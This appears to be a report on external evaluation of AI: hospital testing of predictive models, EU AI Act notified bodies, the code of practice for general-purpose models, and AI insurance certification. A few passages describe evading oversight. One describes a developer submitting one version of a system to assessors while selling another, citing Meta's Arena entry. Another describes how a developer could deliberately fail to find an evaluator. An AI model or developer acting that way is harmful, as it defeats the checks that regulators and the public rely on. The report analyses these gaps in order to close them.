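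| Use | Hospitals using AI for it, 2025 | FDA review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from consultations | 73% | Usually none |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% | Depends on the exemption |
| Interpreting medical images | 55% | Yes |
| Billing | 53% | None |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% | Depends on intended use |

A documentation tool that leaves out an allergy could hurt a patient as badly as a wrong prediction, so whether the FDA regulates a tool does not closely match the risk it poses to patients.

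In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on testing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper would classify the devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the makers held responsible because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Although the makers know their models best, they don't have every hospital's records.

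### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

These figures appear to leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed the same survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). It found that a further 17% of hospitals had tested some or a few of their models for accuracy, and a further 29% had done so for bias.

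Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test their models, as were those that had built their own. Building and testing a model take similar skills, which a hospital that buys one may lack. McDill (2025) reported in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that Nong said poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may suit a very different population. Poorer hospitals therefore have a greater need for local tests that they are less able to run.

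By 2024, the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Between 2023 and 2024, the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in larger systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Only 31% of independent hospitals tested for bias in 2024.

The true gap in local testing could be larger or smaller than this, because hospitals reported on themselves and only about half of those surveyed in 2024 replied. The question also asked about tests using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital that had done no local testing could answer yes because a larger one in its system had run a test.

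### Why small hospitals go without

Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip tests for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff and the belief that nobody requires them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Hospitals, as buyers, each have to pay the fixed cost that discourages sellers from certifying. If a local test costs $50,000, a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year pays $1 per admission, while one with 1,000 admissions pays $50. Each new model needs its own test, and hospitals have to repeat tests when a vendor updates a model or their patient mix changes. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

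Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model well, so money alone would not solve the problem. If a hospital has 1,000 patients a year and 3% develop sepsis, it has 30 cases. Suppose the model catches 18 of them, or 60%. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. Michigan's 1,345 cases gave a margin of under three points. Testing for bias is harder still, because if a fifth of the small hospital's cases are Black patients, it has only six cases from which to judge whether the model works as well for them.

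### The plan for assurance laboratories

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals, technology companies and other organisations, called for a national network of assurance laboratories to test medical AI against common standards. The plan grew to about 30 laboratories, with results in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the institutions that would host them.

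CHAI had some funding of its own but never settled who would fund the tests. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, and some startups agreed to share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still discussing who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how small hospitals would get the results.

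Critics said the plan would let large organisations judge their competitors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, argued that CHAI's leadership favoured established companies such as Google and Microsoft. Republican members of Congress raised a similar concern in June 2024 and warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to CHAI. The argument was reasonable, although Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in it. About half of the hospitals that use predictive AI have developed some of it themselves, so a hospital's laboratory could test a product that competes with the hospital's own and learn its trade secrets.

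CHAI said its draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure would have warned readers about a conflict without removing it. With 30 laboratories, CHAI could have assigned each product at random to a laboratory that had no competing product, much as Gujarat assigns auditors to factories.

The Biden administration supported the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to review so much software. Two senior health officials were non-voting members of CHAI's board until July 2024. That September the deputy health secretary announced that the government would launch a national network of laboratories, but CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he didn't know what the announcement meant.

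The Trump administration met with CHAI at first but turned against it in October 2025. In a newspaper article, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused it of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

This dispute probably did not end the plan. Anderson says it had collapsed in early 2025 because hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already used than about testing tools before buying them. That explanation is convenient for CHAI, and in June 2025 Anderson was still telling members that the laboratories were "not dead". But it could explain why it was unclear who the customers would be, since hospitals that wanted monitoring had little reason to pay for testing.

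### What operates in 2026

The closest thing to the original plan is a service that the software company BeeKeeperAI runs with data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Vendors can test heart failure models on anonymised patient records inside a secure system. These tests cannot show how a model will perform on a hospital's own patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. The American Heart Association has been developing a similar laboratory for models that predict heart disease.

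CHAI now mainly promotes partner companies that help hospitals manage their AI. Their work can be useful, but a company hired to monitor a hospital's tools does not necessarily publish anything others can rely on. In February 2026 CHAI told these companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

Other organisations certify how well hospitals or vendors govern their use of AI. URAC, a health care accreditor, awarded its first three AI accreditations in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has designed a certification for both major health systems and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). These certificates do not replace testing the model itself, because a hospital can have good procedures and still use a model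 that performs badly on its patients.

States are also setting up sandboxes, supervised programmes for trying out medical AI. In December Anderson said the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

### Shared laboratories or local tests

A shared laboratory is the cheaper way to reject a model that performs poorly everywhere. One careful test of Epic's first sepsis model before its release could have revealed its weaknesses to hundreds of hospitals. A laboratory can also compare competing products on the same patients and use a stricter definition of success than the vendor would.

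A central certifier cannot choose the right alert threshold for each hospital or detect when a model's performance declines there. For the second version of Epic's model, there would be no single model to certify, because each of the four health systems had tuned its own. Vendors may offer more models that are tuned locally, since tuning can improve performance, and a central certificate would then provide less information about the model a hospital uses.

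Local monitoring addresses these problems, but small hospitals still bear the costs and have too few cases. A sensible compromise would be for an outside body to write one standard test that runs inside each hospital's record system and sends back only totals. Small hospitals could then pool their results with similar hospitals. Pooling would hide some differences between them, but for a hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year, a combined result from 20 comparable hospitals is probably a better guide than its own.

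Record vendors are well placed to run such a test because they hold the data in a common format. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using the leading vendor's records system tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals, though the leading vendor's customers tend to be larger and richer. But record vendors sell many of the models, so an outside body should control the test and publish the results.

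## Notified bodies and external evaluators under the EU AI Act

The FDA itself decides whether a medical device can go on sale, but the EU leaves most such decisions to notified bodies. These are organisations, usually private, that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also relies on notified bodies to check some AI systems.

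For most high-risk uses, the Act allows developers to check their own systems instead of requiring an outside check.

### Which systems need a notified body

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes biometrics, hiring, education and credit scoring. AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, is also high-risk if that product already needs an outside check. All these systems must go through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether they meet the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and security.

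The developer assesses its own system, without a notified body, for every purpose on the list except biometrics, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will therefore not need the outside auditor it would need in New York, but it will have to meet much broader requirements than New York's calculation of selection rates.

A notified body must assess biometric systems, such as facial recognition and emotion recognition, unless the developer fully applies harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance) or similar specifications from the Commission. A developer that does so can assess its own system. New standards should make notified bodies' assessments more consistent, but they will also let more developers avoid outside assessment.

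None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both the rules for listed purposes, which were due in August 2026, and those for products, which were due a year later.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other listed purposes except biometrics | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
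| Biometrics, with standards fully applied | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, without full use of standards | A notified body, or a public regulator if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Usually the product's notified body | 2 August 2028 |

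Even after these dates, a system can generally stay on the market without an assessment if the same type and model was on sale before them and its design has not changed significantly. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline, though the exemption may not last long for software they redesign often.

Developers also make the first decision about whether a system is high-risk. They can exempt a system whose purpose is on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Employers in New York have similar discretion, but an EU developer must document its reasoning and register the exempt system in an EU database. Regulators will therefore know which companies claimed an exemption and can ask them to justify it.

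The Act gives notified bodies a limited role because, according to its preamble, product certifiers have little experience with these kinds of risk. The Commission can later require outside assessments for the other listed purposes, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of notified bodies could therefore keep hiring and credit systems under self-assessment even if self-assessment works badly.

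### How the assessments work

In an internal assessment, the developer first verifies that its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products (its quality management system) meet the Act's requirements. It then compares the AI system's technical documentation with the requirements, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The developer signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which allows the system to be sold across the EU. No outsider has to see the evidence before the sale, although regulators can ask for it later.

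According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the same material and, where relevant, gets full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the developer's are not good enough. It can also get the trained model and its parameters, but only if all other reasonable means of checking have failed. By contrast, evaluators of frontier models can usually query a model but seldom see its training data.

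If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The developer must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body periodically audits the developer.

The procedure offers some protection against shopping for a lenient assessor. A developer must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. Bond issuers faced no such restriction when they sought several ratings. But a developer can still choose a notified body with a reputation for leniency.

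The 2026 amendments remove that choice for some systems. The Commission's AI Office will oversee outside assessments of certain AI systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform. The Commission will assign each assessment to a notified body. As in Gujarat, the developer will pay the fee but not choose the assessor, although the Commission does not have to choose at random. Few systems will be affected, because most of those the AI Office supervises do not need an outside assessment.

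### AI inside other products

A company that makes medical devices will usually have the same notified body assess the device and the AI inside it. This avoids duplicate work, but it also means exemptions written for ordinary products can apply to AI. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, all from Germany's national accreditation body, mapped the procedures for each type of product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026).

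Researchers found a serious gap in the rules for custom-made medical devices, which generally need no outside check unless they are high-risk implants. A hospital might order custom-made software to guide one patient's treatment, and an error could kill that patient. But the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside check, so the software would also be exempt from the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

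Some makers of toys and boats can avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, they keep this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if they also apply standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

Jacobs and colleagues also pointed out that some procedures test a product without examining how its maker works. This is a poor way to assess AI that may change after sale. The Commission's draft amendments would have added a check on the company but allowed some notified bodies to skip assessing the AI system. The final law requires checks on both the company and the AI system.

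The amendments also moved machinery out of this part of the Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The worst known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they were withdrawn in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

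In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $3,300 to each of the women who had sued it over breast implants. An appeal court reversed the ruling in July 2015. *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reported that TÜV Rheinland had argued its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

A German patient's lawsuit then took the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, a notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left liability to national courts, which apply different rules (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

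In October 2018 France's highest court overturned the decision that had cleared TÜV Rheinland and sent the case to another appeal court, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that because the certifier had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials, it should have investigated further, and might then have discovered that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

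An auditor can compare a company's gel purchases with its implant sales without a laboratory. If each implant holds 300 grams of gel and the company sells 100,000 implants a year, it must buy at least 30 tonnes of gel a year. An auditor who finds invoices for only five tonnes knows that something is wrong.

Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reported that the French courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as another victim of PIP's deception in the criminal case against PIP's executives. TÜV Rheinland could still have been careless, however, and the civil litigation continued for years. French appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021, and the highest court ruled on four of the cases in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

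The 2017 ruling gives certifiers an incentive not to look for evidence of possible problems, because they have to investigate only if they have such evidence. The French ruling partly corrects this by holding certifiers to the checks they claim to have made, though cautious certifiers might respond by claiming to have made fewer.

An AI developer could deceive a notified body in much the same way, by submitting one version of a system and selling another. Meta's customised entry on Arena showed that the model evaluators test can easily differ from the one people use. Documents alone would not reveal the switch, so the notified body would need to test the version on sale, preferably without warning. The AI Act allows extra tests during periodic audits, but its procedure does not mention surprise visits.

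### The shortage after medical device reform

According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules. The resulting Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires surprise audits at least once every five years. It also made every notified body apply for a new designation and required more evidence from manufacturers. These changes addressed the quality of certification but left too few organisations to carry it out.

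The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Manufacturers could keep using certificates issued under the old rules until May 2024 at the latest. But when the Commission proposed extending that deadline in January 2023, only 36 notified bodies had been designated. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but almost 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by then. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, the average wait was 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before.

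Because there were too few notified bodies, the EU extended the deadline in March 2023 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers applied for a new certificate in time. The extension was reasonable, because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed. But it also delayed the remedy for poor certification by several years, letting manufacturers keep selling devices under the rules that had failed in the PIP case.

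### Preparations for AI assessments

Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that an association of medical device notified bodies warned in October 2025 that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. Organisations in a country without such an authority have nowhere to apply for designation.

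The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep a public list of the bodies designated under the Act. It is uncertain how many held a designation in late 2026, but the system was clearly not ready that July, when the EU cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The other reason was that the standards were late. The Commission had originally asked Europe's standards organisations to finish them by April 2025. Without standards, each notified body has to decide for itself what counts as, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two of them could reach different answers. Developers of biometric systems also lose the option of assessing their own systems, which increases the demand for notified bodies just when few are available.

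The amendments let notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices assess the AI in them before getting a separate AI designation, if an earlier review covered their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028. Where product law allows it, they can use a single application for both designations.

This should prevent some of the delays that followed the device reform, but only if these organisations can hire people who understand AI. A notified body with long experience of pacemakers does not necessarily know how to test a machine-learning model for bias. If the EU counts such bodies towards its capacity before they have the right staff, it could avoid another shortage but risk another scandal like the one over PIP breast implants.

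### External evaluators for general-purpose models

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly and applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers can comply with these rules, and it requires external evaluation.

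Signing the Code is optional, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluation terms. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Signatories of the Code must test their own models and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code does not ban developers from paying evaluators. A large consultancy with many clients could therefore qualify more easily than a small non-profit that gets most of its income from one developer.

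The Code's written terms give evaluators generous access. Depending on the test, they should get the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with few or no safeguards. They should also get relevant training data and earlier test results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers cannot store or analyse the evaluators' test prompts and results without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the next test.

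The Code covers a narrower range of harms. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The Code lists discrimination, privacy and environmental damage only as examples to consider when looking for further systemic risks, and it does not mention data labellers' working conditions. External evaluators working under the Code will therefore probably focus on much the same subjects as the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. They may also miss models that developers keep for internal use, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market.

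### When a developer cannot find an evaluator

A signatory does not need an external evaluation if its new model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This exemption is sensible for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the signatory can use any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 as the comparison, even one that no outsider has tested, if it knows that model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

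The Code also excuses a developer that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must allow for the extra uncertainty caused by the missing evaluation when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must also explain to the AI Office how it met these conditions.

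The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the requirement as "reasonable efforts", but the clause only requires the efforts to be early. It doesn't specify what fee, timetable or contract the developer must offer.

This weakens the incentive to search for an evaluator. Suppose an external evaluation costs $500,000 and delays a launch by a week, at a cost of another $2 million. The developer would save $2.5 million by failing to find an evaluator, minus the small cost of the search, unless the added uncertainty stopped the launch. A developer that wanted to fail could offer a low fee, an impossible start date or a contract that no independent evaluator would sign. Even an honest developer has little financial reason to keep looking after the call closes.

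If a developer can't find a qualified external evaluator for one model, later models could also go without external evaluation. A model that completes the Code's risk assessment without an external evaluator can become the safe comparison for similar models, which then don't need an external evaluation either. If developers can release models without hiring evaluators, fewer organisations will invest in becoming qualified, so the shortage that justifies the exemption could last longer.

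There is still a good case for some exemption. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a strict rule could delay harmless models when every evaluator is busy. If only one organisation could test for a particular risk, it could charge almost any price or decide when a product launched. Developers might also hire unqualified evaluators to satisfy the rule, and the public could mistake the result for real assurance. Smaller companies would suffer most, although they can ask the AI Office for help finding an evaluator.

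Under medical device law, by contrast, a new high-risk device cannot go on sale until a notified body has certified it, even when there is a shortage of notified bodies. This protects patients from untested devices but can deprive them of useful ones. The Code avoids such delays by accepting that some models will have no outside evaluation. A better compromise would be to keep the exemption but require developers to publish their call for evaluators, the terms they offered and their reasons for rejecting any applicants. The AI Office and rival evaluators could then judge whether the search was genuine.

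The AI Office could also test these models itself. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft of the Code named the office as a possible tester alongside third parties. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Evaluators in the United States, by contrast, need developers' consent for access.

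If the AI Office routinely tested models that had no external evaluator, a developer that failed to find one would no longer escape scrutiny. The office has too few staff to do this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The July amendments promise the office adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

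## Insurers as a source of testing and certification

An insurer that covers the damage an AI system causes has a reason to pay for accurate tests. If it underestimates the system's risk, it charges too little and loses money on claims. If it overestimates the risk, it charges too much and loses the customer to a competitor. Rating agencies were in a different position, because investors took the loss when an agency rated a bond too highly.

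Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, and so has an interest in the answer.

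### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected many unproven installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Two insurers' associations then funded a laboratory where he could test electrical parts and building materials. He opened it in a fire patrol station with $350 of equipment and signed the first test report in March 1894. Insurers were still following the work closely in 1912, when the president of their national board reported that the laboratory needed more space (Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 49*).

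By 1916 manufacturers' testing fees covered the costs of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and insurers stopped supporting it directly. The companies whose products UL tested were now paying for its work, much as issuers began paying the rating agencies decades later. UL probably avoided the rating agencies' problems partly because insurers still used its mark to decide what to cover. If UL had approved dangerous wiring, insurers would have paid for the fires and had good reason to stop trusting the mark.

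*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 plan for AI insurance by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, presents UL as a model. AIUC staff led the work, with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers. Its examples include UL's 1996 standard for devices that cut the power when faulty wiring sparks. The US electrical code began requiring the devices in 1999, and home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other improvements to homes may explain part of the fall. The standard came 80 years after insurers stopped funding UL, so the example is better evidence for certification than for having insurers pay for it.

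### Which insurers exclude AI and which cover it

As of March 2026, ordinary business policies that don't mention AI accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that has not noticed a risk will not pay to test for it. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. "Mature" is a higher standard than "adequate", but the difference suggests that many underwriters had not checked.

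Insurers that have noticed the risk often exclude it. Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, according to MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury linked to generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026).

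Jones Day (2026) notes that the exclusion applies to losses "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, which covers agents as well as chatbots. If a company uses a chatbot to draft a safety manual and a worker who follows it gets hurt, the insurer and the company could easily disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over such wording.

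W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. S&P Global reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators to let them limit AI claims. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the approval rate doesn't show how many policies contain one. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that some insurers go further than ISO and exclude any loss that involves the use or development of AI.

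A smaller group of companies sells cover for AI failures. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organisation, backed by insurers at Lloyd's. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, offers American companies up to $8.5 million (Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*). Beazley has confirmed that its cyber policies apply when AI contributes to an attack, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). Trout and colleagues found standalone AI policies with limits of up to $50 million.

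Insurers traditionally assess a customer with a yearly questionnaire, which customers often answer wrongly. Some newer companies want to check for themselves. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes the startup Harbor's plan to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require regular tests of how an agent performs in its actual job, how it withstands deliberate attacks, and whether a group of agents can contain an error by one of them. They also recommend lower premiums for customers who give evaluators deeper access, which could persuade owners to open systems they would otherwise keep closed.

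### AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and a policy

In 2025 AIUC launched a scheme in which companies that sell AI agents can have them certified against its standard, AIUC-1, and then buy insurance. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that certified systems could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags.

The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. To limit false answers, for example, it calls for filters that check responses against source material. The agent must also reach set scores in tests. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no scores.

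According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology, then tests its agent for problems such as false answers, data leaks and unsafe actions. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, another auditor, says this examination includes reviewing code, settings and logs. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the audit is annual. A company with good procedures already in place may need only five to ten weeks to get certified, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

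ElevenLabs, an AI voice company valued at $11 billion, was the first to buy a policy based on the certificate. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

AIUC has conflicting roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company under review chooses which agent to certify and hires its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings that issuers pay for. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

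How convincing this is depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays itself. An insurance startup that sells policies backed by other companies' money, as Armilla and Testudo do, typically earns commission while its backers pay most of the claims. The startup's incentives can then resemble a rating agency's, unless the backers check its work or tie its pay to later losses.

The AIUC-1 certificate also does not cover the companies that supply the underlying models. A company must "implement or document" safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

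### Harms an insurer has little reason to test for

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI changes too fast for old claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Insurers can still cover risks for which they have little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report of the period had estimated one per 20,000 years. A shortage of claims also makes tests more valuable to insurers, because they have little other evidence.

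A more lasting problem is that insurers pay only when a customer suffers a loss or owes somebody money. Poor working conditions for data labellers seldom lead to a claim against a company that uses the model. Discrimination can lead to one, and the tutoring company in the federal age-bias case paid $365,000 to settle, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. An insurer of hiring software therefore has some reason to test for bias, though many wrongly rejected applicants will never make a claim.

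The limit on a policy matters most for catastrophic risks. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $500,000 evaluation would lead to repairs that halve the chance. The evaluation would prevent $5 million of harm on average, ten times its cost. But an insurer that has to pay at most $50 million would save only $25,000 on average (0.0005 × $50 million), one-twentieth of the evaluation's cost, and would save nothing if the policy excluded catastrophes.

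Insurers also worry about many small claims arriving together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. The exclusion would protect insurers from bankruptcy but remove their reason to test the model.

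Insurers are therefore better suited to testing the products that companies build on these models. Such tests would still be useful, because most agents have no documented outside tests.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest existing comparison, and its record is mixed. For years insurers did not share their loss data and could not agree on which security measures to require. Trout and colleagues argue that when premiums were low, competition for customers stopped insurers from insisting on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They think stricter requirements might have reduced the surge in ransomware that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

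Insurers now broadly agree on some minimum security measures, including multi-factor authentication, and can scan an applicant's systems from outside within minutes. In 2021 several large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data. These changes show that insurers can demand better security, but not that insured companies suffer fewer breaches than similar uninsured ones. Insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an insured company's average breach, so insurers have less reason to prevent breaches than if they covered the full loss.

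Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who describe insurers that underpriced risk to gain market share or encouraged customers to treat safety as box-ticking. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since argued from the experience of cybersecurity that insurance has limits as a way to make AI safer.

Insurance for anaesthetists had better results. From the 1980s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Researchers widely credit the project with a large part of the improvement, though better equipment and training would have helped too.

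AI insurers could pool their data in the same way, but they may need new safety measures. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risk, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

### Compulsory cover and government backing

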